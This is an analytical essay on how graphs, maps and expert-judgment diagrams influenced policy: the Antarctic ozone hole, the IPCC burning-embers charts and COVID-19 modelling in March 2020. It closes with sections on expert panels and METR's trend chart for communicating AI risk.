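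In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, and NASA's satellite maps made the loss look like a hole. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which eventually ended most CFC production, and the popular account is that the maps led them to sign it.

### The graph and the satellite maps

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley Bay station in 1957. At sea-level pressure, the ozone overhead in October, early spring in Antarctica, would have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick in 1975 but less than 2 in 1984. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* reports that Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, at first thought the decline was peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

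Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the figures in *Nature* that May, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985). They noted that recent computer models had predicted only small changes in ozone for at least the next decade. As Grevsmühl describes in *A visual history of the ozone hole* (2017), their graphs showed October and February separately, and only the October values fell. A faulty instrument would probably have lowered the values for both months.

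The paper attracted little attention until NASA's maps appeared later that year. An instrument on the Nimbus-7 satellite took about 140,000 readings a day. NASA's scientists drew contour lines and gave each wide band of values a single colour, with blue and violet for the lowest, which made a gradual thinning appear to have a sharp edge. When *The New York Times* printed a map in black and white on 7 November 1985, the shading made the centre look empty, although a layer of ozone just under 1.9 millimetres thick remained.

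According to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), a history of the ozone maps, an expert panel concluded months after the Montreal talks that the satellite instrument had overstated ozone depletion.

Joseph Farman recalled that the maps set off the first important public reaction to his team's paper. The maps showed ozone loss across a continent, whereas the line graph covered one research station. They also came from NASA, which was far better known than the British team and had independently confirmed the team's result. The reaction therefore doesn't show that a coloured map persuades better than a line graph.

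### From Vienna to London

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which calls for research and cooperation but sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish the Antarctic measurements |
| November 1985 | *The New York Times* prints a satellite map |
| September 1986 | A coalition of US companies that make or use CFCs accepts international controls |
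| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on a protocol begin |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce the first results of research flights over Antarctica |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports, and DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs |

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. While negotiators were settling the last compromises, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 over Antarctica to measure the gases involved. They found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. They announced these findings two weeks after the signing, so they can't have influenced the treaty.

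The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, then reviewed all the earlier measurements. It found that ozone had also declined slightly over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic loss. Richard Heckert, chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had told the US Senate that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. After the panel reported, DuPont announced it would phase out production.

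### Did the picture produce the treaty?

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the Montreal Protocol as "spurred on by the discovery" of the ozone hole, and EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* claims that international efforts to regulate CFCs made little progress before the discovery. The short interval between the discovery and the treaty makes this plausible, but governments had already planned to move quickly. At Vienna, two months before the British paper appeared, they authorised the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks on a protocol and aim to finish within two years. They signed it two and a half years after the Vienna meeting.

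Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said that negotiators deliberately set the hole aside. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that most scientists then considered it an anomaly because it didn't fit the models and might have had a natural cause. If negotiators had relied on it, research that traced the hole to the weather could have discredited their whole case. They instead used models of average global ozone loss.

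Benedick had a reason to stress this. He presents the treaty as a triumph of foresight, in which governments acted against a still theoretical danger, and their decision would look less remarkable if the ozone hole had prompted it. However, Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, examined the records of the negotiations and the scientific advice and found them all consistent with Benedick's claim.

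But official records can't show what delegates were thinking about. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international assessment of ozone research, told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann that the maps had an important effect on negotiators, especially those from the European Community, the main opponent of controls. Another delegate told Grundmann that Watson had shown pictures of the hole at the start of the talks. This delegate compared the negotiators to jurors who hear evidence that the judge then rules out: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

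These interviews are good evidence that delegates saw the pictures, but weaker evidence that the pictures changed the treaty. Watson described the success of his own presentations, and both men spoke after the hole had become famous and scientists had proved its cause.

Scholars who think the hole mattered disagree about how. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that it created "a sense of crisis", which made it easier to accept controls before the science was settled. In her account, the hole influenced how people interpreted the existing evidence, even though it was not part of the formal case. Grundmann (2002) puts more weight on the public, arguing in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* that a network of campaigners and outspoken scientists, including Rowland, alarmed people in several countries, and that this alarm did more than scientific consensus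 to bring about controls. Many colleagues had considered Rowland an extremist, but the discovery of the hole made him more credible.

Public alarm explains American policy better than it explains Europe's change of position. Grundmann found eight articles on the subject in *The New York Times* in the weeks before the signing, but only two in the German press. A television documentary showed NASA's images to British viewers on 3 September 1987, shortly before the final talks began. *New Scientist* supported a strict treaty in its articles throughout the period but printed no pictures of the hole.

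Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, said in February 1987 that a cut of more than 10 to 20% over the next decade was not feasible. Maps of the ozone hole had been in newspapers for over a year by then, so they had not persuaded him that governments would accept a large cut. The prospects for one improved over the next seven months. Lang later wrote that the US delegation had used the media to raise public expectations, but he left open whether this or a European rethink had changed the European Community's position.

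The maps probably made delegates more worried and inaction harder to defend. No evidence shows that the maps prompted the negotiations or determined the size of the cuts.

The hole had a clearer influence after the signing. Benedick writes that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once scientists had proved in March 1988 that CFCs were to blame. The hole also gave governments a target. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen over decades from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 3 by 1988, and ozone had collapsed only after chlorine passed 2. Holding chlorine at 3 would have made the hole permanent, so governments had to bring it back to 2 or less. A treaty that only halved CFC use was not enough, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. This argument depended on measurements and an agreed cause, and would have been just as strong without the coloured maps.

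### Law, industry, substitutes and skin cancer

The United States restricted the use of CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, after Molina and Rowland's warning but long before anyone discovered the ozone hole. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not need proof of harm. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the EPA to draw up a plan to protect the ozone layer while the science was still uncertain. American law helps explain why the US wanted other countries to accept controls, but not why the Europeans agreed.

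American companies also became less hostile to controls. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont broke the industry's united opposition in 1986 by supporting an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. Benedick considers the companies' acceptance of controls important, and recalls that they stayed out of a late attempt by some Reagan administration officials to weaken the treaty. But a limit on growth is much weaker than a 50% cut, and *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* notes that even the largest US companies opposed a binding treaty until the last few months. The companies' shift made some agreement more likely, but it doesn't explain why the treaty was so strict.

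Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had made political action easier long before 1987. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and spray cans were fairly easy to convert, but the industry was much less ready to convert refrigeration. In 1988 observers didn't expect companies to make HFC-134a, one of the main replacements, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990.

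The treaty probably caused much of that acceleration, since it assured companies that the market for CFCs would shrink. DuPont increased its spending on substitutes to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Substitutes therefore explain the London phase-out better than they explain the original signing. Falkner goes further and argues that the companies' technology choices largely determined how quickly governments tightened the treaty.

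Fear of skin cancer also helped the case for controls. The danger of ultraviolet radiation had been part of the argument since the 1970s, so this fear did not depend on the hole. In March 1987 a Swiss television programme gave an estimate that skin cancer rates would rise by 12 to 24%, though such figures were highly uncertain.

The fear also made opponents easier to ridicule. Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, proposed that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and newspapers mocked this as the "Ray-Ban plan". Benedick believes that when Congress, scientists and the public objected to such arguments, the backlash helped lead Reagan to reaffirm his support for strong controls. An official could understand that dispute without knowing any atmospheric chemistry.

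### A chart of damage already present

The October graph showed a loss that had already happened. The National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* calls the loss "the first unmistakable sign of human-induced change in the global environment". Explaining the harm took few steps, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes more skin cancer. By contrast, an epidemic forecast shows harm that may still be avoided, and METR's curve shows a capability that becomes harmful only if several other things go wrong.

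The harm to people was still a prediction in 1987. The hole was over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and the few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the earth's surface showed it decreasing. The graph also didn't show what had caused the ozone loss, so negotiators were reluctant to use it.

The graph also came late. Chlorine had tripled before Antarctic ozone declined, and thirty years of records from the middle latitudes had shown no statistically significant decline. An official who asked for a trend chart in 1975 would have seen a nearly flat line and might have concluded that CFCs were safe. Molina and Rowland's warning was the better guide then, although nobody had predicted that the first severe loss would be over Antarctica.

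## The IPCC's burning-embers diagrams of expert judgment

In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published a chart of the harm experts expected from global warming. It relied on their judgment because harm from warming that hadn't happened yet, such as 3°C, couldn't be measured. Governments had committed themselves in a 1992 treaty to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without specifying how much warming would be dangerous. The chart was meant to help them decide.

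The vertical axis shows the rise in average global temperature since 1990. Five columns, which the authors nicknamed burning embers, run from white through yellow to red as the expected harm becomes more severe or widespread. Each covers one "reason for concern":

- damage to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm, with poor countries especially vulnerable
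- total harm worldwide, including economic losses
- large-scale changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet

The colours of the embers come from expert judgment, not from an instrument or model, but they are easy to mistake for measured data. The embers have a scale in degrees, and the IPCC's summary for policymakers showed them next to a graph of temperatures that climate models projected up to 2100. A reader could pick a projected temperature and look across to see how red the embers were at that height. A Greenpeace article later told readers to do this with a finger.

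### How the authors chose the colours in 2001

For his history of the diagram, the geographer Martin Mahony drew on 13 interviews with scientists who worked on it between 1999 and 2009. Scientists working on the 2001 version reviewed the published research and debated where each colour should begin. One recalled having a few data points for some parts of the chart and none for others. They deliberately blurred the boundaries between colours because they couldn't say that 1.9°C was good and 2.1°C was bad.

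An early draft went from green to red, like a traffic light, but the authors dropped the green because many people took it to mean there was no risk. Another draft used blue to show that slight warming might bring economic gains, as one economist on the team had found. Other studies found losses from the start, so the team removed it. An environmental economist told Mahony that the authors, exhausted and thinking nobody would take the chart seriously, had ended up with more red than they had agreed on. Others on the team considered the colours extremely conservative.

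The columns were also ordered partly for looks. From the second column to the fifth, the yellow begins progressively higher, forming a rising diagonal. Each column covers a different subject, so the diagonal is not a trend, though it looks like one.

In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider turned the colours back into numbers by treating the temperature at which each column began to turn red as an estimate of where danger starts. They calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous climate change from about 45% to near zero. Those percentages depended partly on boundaries that the IPCC had deliberately left vague.

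### A more formal procedure

In *Burning embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020) argue for a more transparent way of making the diagrams. Several of them had worked on IPCC reports. The table compares their descriptions of the 2001 procedure and the one for the IPCC's 2019 report on land.

| Step | 2001 | 2019 land report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing evidence | Authors assessed published research | Authors put findings from over 300 articles in a shared database |
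| Defining risk levels | Broad descriptions | Agreed criteria, some with numbers of people or hectares affected |
| Individual judgments | No systematic procedure | Eight experts each gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate for every change of colour, with reasons |
| Revision | Authors responded to reviewers' comments | Experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could change their own |
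| Discussion | Lead authors' meetings | A facilitator led a discussion until the group agreed |
| Showing uncertainty | Blurred boundaries | Blurred boundaries and a confidence rating for each |

The experts had to balance precision against confidence. A narrow range, such as 1.8 to 2.0°C, is more informative to a policymaker than a range of 1 to 3°C, but experts can be less confident that it is right.

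The later procedure makes it easier for outsiders to find out why a column turns red at a particular temperature, but it doesn't show that the temperature is correct. Eight people can follow a careful procedure and still share a mistake, and Zommers and colleagues say the panel should have been more diverse.

### Why the 2007 report left the diagram out

The IPCC's 2007 assessment updated the reasons for concern in words but did not include a burning-embers diagram. According to Mahony, a small group of American authors decided over dinner to propose an updated version. It was too late to add it to their chapter, so they offered it for the summary for policymakers, which governments had to approve at a meeting in Brussels that April.

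Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed the diagram as "too much of a judgment". According to a published record of the meeting, Switzerland found it too vague. Italy supported it because policymakers already knew the 2001 version, and Spain also wanted it in the summary. The US asked for more time and suggested putting it in a later report. The next day, participants agreed to leave the diagram out. Some scientists also thought the colours too subjective, and opponents could point out that the underlying chapter contained no such diagram.

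Schneider blamed the four governments' dependence on fossil fuels. Mahony thinks economic interests are only part of the explanation, because countries also differ in what they accept as objective evidence. American reviewers had complained that the draft chapter strayed "too far from the science into normative policy judgements". A German reviewer of the 2001 report, by contrast, worried that the embers made climate change look less urgent than it was, since coral reefs and glaciers were already being damaged. The fossil fuel explanation also fits Russia less well than Saudi Arabia, because at the same Brussels meeting Russia opposed an American attempt, backed by Saudi Arabia, to delete a sentence about dangerous interference with the climate.

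Schneider said that the four governments accepted the text but refused the figure. If so, this is close to a fair comparison of formats, because the same authors presented the same judgments in words and in colour. It suggests these governments expected the figure to have more influence than the text, though they may have been wrong. But the objection that the chapter had no diagram applied only to the figure, and could also explain the refusal.

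### Publication in 2009

The diagram's supporters then submitted it to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers criticised its subjectivity and asked for clearer support for the authors' decisions. It finally appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Assessing dangerous climate change*, Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009) based the new colours on their own judgment of research published since 2001.

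They printed the old and new embers side by side, and red began at much lower temperatures in the new ones. One later comparison found that, averaged across the columns, the midpoint between moderate and high risk had fallen from 2.85°C to 1.5°C. The embers changed over those eight years because experts revised their judgment of the risk at each degree of warming, not because the climate had become more dangerous.

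Zommers and colleagues attribute most of this change to new research. Some of it may also reflect turnover among the writers, since only two of the 19 people who wrote the 2007 chapter had worked on the 2001 one. Definitions also changed. In 2001 white meant little or no risk, but from 2014 it meant that scientists could not yet detect harm and attribute it to climate change. That stricter test probably helps explain why the 2014 report showed the risk from extreme weather beginning at a slightly higher temperature.

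The embers reached senior officials. In 2010 Gary Yohe, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, published an American version with an extra column on national security, which he prepared with the US Department of Defense. Mahony reports that John Holdren, the White House science adviser, showed the paper to President Obama. This is evidence that the embers received attention, but not that they changed Obama's beliefs or decisions.

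Zommers and colleagues also write that IPCC reports informed the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The burning-embers diagrams may have helped governments defend that goal, but they can't be its source, because the European Union adopted a 2°C limit in 1996.

### What the shading can hide

Suppose a column fades from yellow to red between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. The harm may grow gradually over that range, or every expert may be unsure where high risk begins. Or half the experts may be confident that it begins at 1.5°C and the other half that it begins at 2.5°C. The shading looks the same in all three cases, though an official might want to question the two camps in the last one.

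Critics have asked the IPCC to show the full range of experts' judgments and any disagreements. Zommers and colleagues accept that early reports didn't explain their methods, and they recommend publishing the procedure, the data and the scores. They also point to the confidence ratings that the IPCC introduced in its 2014 report. These only partly address the criticism, because each rating combines the amount of evidence with how consistent the evidence is. A medium rating can mean either that there are few studies or that the studies conflict.

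A finished column may not show which boundary the experts found hardest to agree on. For the land report's column on the stability of food supplies, the experts' estimates moved closer together between the first and second rounds for two of the three changes of colour, but hardly moved for the change from moderate to high risk. The group then discussed all three and settled on one temperature range for each.

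Readers may also misjudge the colours. Shading came last in Cleveland and McGill's ranking of visual judgments, so people probably read the temperature scale more accurately than they judge how much worse one shade is than another. The German reviewer warned that in a black-and-white copy, serious harm would appear to begin only at 2 to 3°C. That comment and the confusion over green come from people who looked at drafts, so they are weaker evidence than a test of whether officials understand the chart. The review by Zommers and colleagues covers how experts choose the colours but reports no such test.

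### A panel of 272 AI experts

The 2026 Delphi study by Noetel and colleagues used a similar procedure for AI. For each risk they knew about, experts from 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable steps. Between rounds, the experts read one another's reasons and the group's ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

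The study's main chart has a curve for each risk, showing how the experts, on average, spread their points across the five levels. A separate grid has risks as rows and 14 industries as columns, with stronger colour where the median expert considered an industry more vulnerable. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

Averages, like blurred colours, can hide disagreement. The experts gave an average 21.5% chance that, without new safeguards, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, would cause a catastrophe. The 95% interval, from about 17% to 26%, shows how precisely the study estimated that average, not the range of answers. If half the experts had said 0% and the other half 43%, the average would have been the same.

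The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, although their typical forecasts of harm were similar. Noetel and colleagues set a threshold for consensus on vulnerability but not on severity. When asked to rate the vulnerability of groups such as AI users and developers, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings and only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. They also disagreed more about moderately vulnerable industries. Officials should therefore be most cautious about the middle shades of the grid, which may mean that experts disagree rather than that they all expect moderate harm.

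The ranking of risks is also less certain than it looks, because the three risks rated most severe all had an average score of 3.49 out of 5, and the fifth had 3.44. The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, because some members volunteered and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer.

The panel included people who work in government, so some officials may have helped produce the ratings. The study gives no evidence that any government has used them.

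### An ember for AI

Neither of the study's charts shows how risk changes as AI becomes more capable. An AI version of the embers would need a measure of capability on its vertical axis, and METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. Experts could judge how serious each risk would be if AI could complete tasks that take a person a day, a week or a month. METR's trend could then appear next to the embers, as the temperature projections did in 2001.

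An official could learn more from this combination than from METR's chart alone, which shows no harms. It would also be more specific than the 2023 extinction statement, because the experts would have to say how capable AI must become before each risk is high. If that threshold later changed, officials could ask whether new evidence or a new panel was the reason.

But a time horizon is a poorer guide to harm than temperature is. Warming damages coral reefs directly, whereas a more capable AI model may do little harm if its safeguards hold. Experts would need to draw separate columns for strong and weak safeguards, as the Delphi panel gave separate answers for its two scenarios. Even then, officials could check METR's measurements but would have to trust the experts about the colours. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation could accept the trend and dismiss the embers as too subjective.

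## Epidemic curves and model reports in March 2020

In March 2020, British and American officials had days to decide how to respond to COVID-19. The "flatten the curve" drawing spread around the world that month, as did Report 9, in which modellers at Imperial College London estimated how many people would die under different policies. British records show that ministers were already changing course before Imperial published the report. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020) lists a CNN headline that gives the popular account, that American and British strategy "shifted" after the report.

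### The drawing

The "flatten the curve" chart shows two imaginary epidemics, one without protective measures (a tall, narrow curve of infections) and one with them (a low, wide curve). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an early version in 2007. *The Economist* adapted it in February 2020 but left out the CDC's message that protective measures could also reduce the total number of infections, according to *'Flatten the curve' was everywhere, but it didn't change people's pandemic attitudes* (Hamilton, 2021).

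On 28 February, the population health analyst Drew Harris posted a version of the flatten-the-curve chart with a dotted line showing the health system's capacity (PhillyVoice, 2020). He explained that keeping cases under the line could mean a patient gets an intensive care bed instead of "being treated in the parking lot tent" (IDSC's *Why the Flatten-the-Curve Chart Worked*).

The curves were illustrations, not plots of data. The line marking hospital capacity had no measured height, and the artist drew the lower curve beneath it. A reader could easily conclude that slowing the epidemic moderately would be enough to protect hospitals.

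Nan Li and Amanda Molder surveyed 500 American adults about the drawing in July and August 2020. Hamilton reports that 74% had seen it, but they were no more willing to keep their distance than people who hadn't. By then nearly everyone had heard the advice from other sources, so the survey is weak evidence of the drawing's effect in March. People who had seen it did rely less on their trust in scientists when judging whether the pandemic could be controlled. Perhaps the drawing let them work through the argument themselves, though one survey can't establish that.

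### How Report 9 reached 510,000 deaths

Imperial's model, CovidSim, simulates individuals in households, schools and workplaces. Infected people pass the virus to others there and in the wider community. The modellers assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and also tried values from 2 to 2.6. They assumed that people who recovered would be immune throughout the simulation, that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, and that 30% of those would need intensive care.

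If nobody did anything to slow the virus, about 81% of people would catch it. A reader can roughly check the headline figure of 510,000 deaths by hand. In a population of 65 million, 81% is about 53 million people, and if just under 1% of them die, the total is close to 510,000. The same method gave 2.2 million deaths for the United States.

Report 9, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, also estimated the effects of different combinations of measures. The table shows the estimates for Great Britain over two years, assuming the measures began once 400 COVID-19 patients a week were entering intensive care.

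| Measures | Deaths | Peak intensive care beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Isolating cases and their households, social distancing | 98,000 | 10,000 |
| Isolating cases, social distancing, closing schools and universities | 53,000 | 5,700 |
| All of these | 39,000 | 4,900 |

These suppression policies aim to make each infected person infect fewer than one other on average, so that the epidemic shrinks. Mitigation, the policy Britain was pursuing in early March, aimed only to slow the epidemic and lower its peak. Report 9 estimated that mitigation would about halve deaths but still leave demand for intensive care at least eight times higher than hospitals could meet. If the "flatten the curve" drawing had used these numbers, even its lower curve would have peaked far above the line for hospital capacity.

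### Britain from 9 to 23 March

The British government got most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Key themes, lessons and recommendations* (Hallett, 2025), part of the official Covid-19 Inquiry's report, says that SAGE provides consensus scientific advice and does not make policy.

| Date | Evidence or warning | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
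| 9 March | A brief for the government's emergency committee covers worst-case demand for hospital beds; Italy announces a national lockdown | |
| 10 March | Neil Ferguson, head of the Imperial team, asks Downing Street officials if they know what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like | |
| 12 March | | People with symptoms must stay at home for seven days |
| 13 March | SAGE sees the first systematic hospital data, and NHS England says it could not cope | |
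| 14 March | Imperial prepares slides comparing mitigation with suppression | Boris Johnson and his advisers discuss a new strategy |
| 15 March | Senior ministers probably see the slides | |
| 16 March | Imperial publishes Report 9 | Johnson asks everyone to avoid non-essential contact |
| 18 March | | Schools to close after 20 March |
| 20 March | | Pubs, restaurants and gyms must close |
| 23 March | | Johnson orders people to stay at home |

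The government had heard warnings of a huge death toll before 16 March. On 2 March, a committee of modellers warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. The next day, SAGE considered a paper concluding that, in the worst case, demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply however well mitigation worked. Graham Medley, who helped lead the modelling committee, told the Inquiry it had been clear in February that the virus would overwhelm hospitals (BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

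Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that officials seemed to treat such projections as unlikely to happen. After the meeting on 10 March, he emailed graphs of the expected epidemic to Ben Warner, a Downing Street adviser. He described the epidemic as "in the natural disaster category" and wrote that if ministers found the numbers unacceptable, they had to say so immediately. He also wrote that the cure could be worse than the disease. He was warning about the consequences of the current plan but did not recommend a lockdown.

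On 13 March Ferguson asked NHS England's representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, even with extra beds. They said hospitals could not. He had heard NHS staff suggest this informally, but never on the record at SAGE. At the same meeting, a Downing Street official wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad, and a colleague replaced the last two words with an expletive, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

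The next day Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, messaged a group that included the prime minister about what it would take "to stop NHS falling over", according to a chronology published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Ferguson says Report 9 reflected a decision the government had "already fundamentally" made by 15 March. His team had started writing the report on 12 March, partly because the public wanted to see the modelling behind government policy.

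Imperial's modelling still influenced policy, because officials had seen much of it before publication. According to the government's page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the results had informed policy "in recent weeks". The slides of 14 March probably did more to change policy than the published report, but the report then helped the government explain its decision.

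The effects of the slides and the hospital data are hard to separate because both arrived within about two days. But similar projections had failed to change the policy for almost two weeks. The new elements on 13 March were data from British hospitals and a plain answer from the people who ran those hospitals. This evidence made the projection believable, and the projection showed ministers what would happen if they did nothing.

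The Inquiry's report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), calls the crisis in Italy a clear warning sign that should have prompted urgent planning. Italy also showed that a European democracy could impose restrictions that many British officials had thought impossible. Ferguson doubted at first that China's measures would work, and he was not convinced that Britain could adopt them until northern Italy did so in late February. France and Spain also announced closures between 12 and 14 March, so Britain increasingly stood out. These closures can explain why ministers felt pressure to act, but not why their discussions centred on hospital capacity.

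Report 9 explains the stay-at-home order of 23 March even less well, because it did not model such an order. The strictest policy it modelled resembled the measures announced from 16 to 20 March. Shortly before 21 March, officials told ministers that London's intensive care units would probably be full in 15 days, or nine at worst, according to records published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

### The White House

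On 16 March, Donald Trump issued guidelines for Americans to avoid restaurants, unnecessary travel and groups of more than ten for 15 days. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told reporters that officials had new information from a model and had been working with groups in Britain. She said distancing had the biggest effect of all the measures in the model. Her remarks publicly linked modelling to policy more directly than the British government did that day. But Trump had already restricted travel from Europe on 11 March and declared a national emergency on 13 March, and many states had closed their schools.

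On 31 March Birx showed the public a chart with two curves, one for 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without any measures and the other for 100,000 to 240,000 with them. Trump had extended the guidelines two days earlier, so the public presentation can't have caused that decision. But his advisers had already shown him the projections privately, and he cited the 2.2 million figure when he announced the extension. He also talked about television pictures of body bags at Elmhurst Hospital, near where he grew up in Queens. Nothing he said shows whether the projection or the pictures mattered more.

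### Attacks on the model

When Imperial released a tidied version of the CovidSim code that spring, software engineers complained that the program was old and hard to follow. They also found a real fault, which was that it could give different answers when run twice with the same settings. Some variation is normal, because the model uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, and researchers average over many runs. But runs that start from the same random numbers should give the same result.

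The fault did not invalidate the main results. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published files for regenerating the report's tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns a study's code. Such a check confirms that the code produces the published numbers but does not test whether its assumptions are right.

Comparing CovidSim with other models is a better test. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine got very similar results from a much simpler model, which divides the population into groups instead of simulating individuals. Imperial's own simpler model later gave almost identical figures for Britain. A programming error peculiar to CovidSim therefore can't explain the projected disaster, although all the models could have shared a mistaken assumption.

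Some of the modellers' assumptions were wrong. They treated children as no less susceptible than adults, which exaggerated the benefit of closing schools. They assumed that people over 70 could cut their contacts by 75% under mitigation, which Ferguson considered optimistic. They also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Their fastest scenario, with infections doubling every 3.8 days, turned out to be about right or slightly too slow.

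The assumed death rate mattered less to the policy than critics supposed. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to this rate, so halving it to about 0.5% would halve the toll to about 255,000. Ferguson argues that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even with a rate of 0.3%.

The figure of 510,000 deaths described what would happen if neither governments nor ordinary people changed their behaviour. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* acknowledges that people probably would change theirs even without orders. The figure also left out any extra deaths caused by full hospitals. The most common error was to treat it as a forecast and then judge it wrong because the actual toll was much lower.

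A fairer test of Report 9 uses the scenario closest to what happened, in which the full set of measures was adopted. For that scenario, Report 9 projected 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, or 48,000 if the virus spread faster. The Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of those in the first wave, which implies about 48,000 deaths in England alone within a few months. By this test, Report 9 was not too pessimistic, although the comparison is rough because the real restrictions were stricter and started later in the epidemic.

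Nobody can observe what would have happened without any restrictions. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, where the government had lifted most restrictions by autumn 2020 and about 0.25% of the population died in two months. The same share of Great Britain's population would be about 160,000 people. That is far below the projected 510,000, but Bulgaria's deaths came from a single wave, and they suggest that voluntary caution alone would not have prevented a catastrophe.

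Governments can misuse a no-action scenario too. When Trump extended the guidelines, he said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean everyone had done a very good job. Almost any policy looks successful compared with the 2.2 million deaths projected if nothing were done. Estimates of the effect of earlier action raise a similar problem. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting the 23,000 figure as settled fact, although it came from a model by Ferguson's team. They are right that it is an estimate, but that doesn't show it is wrong.

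### What the capacity line did

A rising curve of infections doesn't tell an official when to act. The capacity line marks a level above which some patients go without treatment, and the point where the curve crosses it has a date. If demand for beds doubles at a constant pace, the time until hospitals are full is:

days left = doubling time × log₂(capacity ÷ current demand)

If patients fill a quarter of the beds, demand has to double twice to fill them all. That takes 12 days if demand doubles every six days, but fewer than eight if it doubles every 3.8 days. Doubling the number of beds would delay the shortage by only one doubling time. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, and the formula lets them calculate the number of days instead of guessing.

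British officials applied this reasoning to London. They thought demand was doubling every five to seven days and aimed to stretch that to 21 days, which would keep patient numbers within the extra capacity hospitals were creating. Capacity also affected the choice of measures. SAGE still considered closing schools one of the less effective ways to lower the peak, but in mid-March it advised that closures might be necessary to bring demand for intensive care below capacity, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry records.

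Hospital capacity is a less sharp limit than the line in the drawing suggests. Hospitals can add beds and give each nurse more patients, so care gets worse before anyone is turned away. Johnson and his health secretary, Matt Hancock, maintained that the virus never overwhelmed the NHS. The Inquiry called this a matter of semantics and found that patients did not always get the care they needed, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 3 report*.

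### Is there a capacity line for AI?

An equivalent line on an AI trend chart would have to use the same units as the curve, have a measurable height, and mark a point where harm begins. The obvious candidate on METR's chart is 167 hours, the length of a month's work, which its 2025 trend reaches in mid-2029. That gives officials a date, but no particular harm begins when AI reaches 167 hours.

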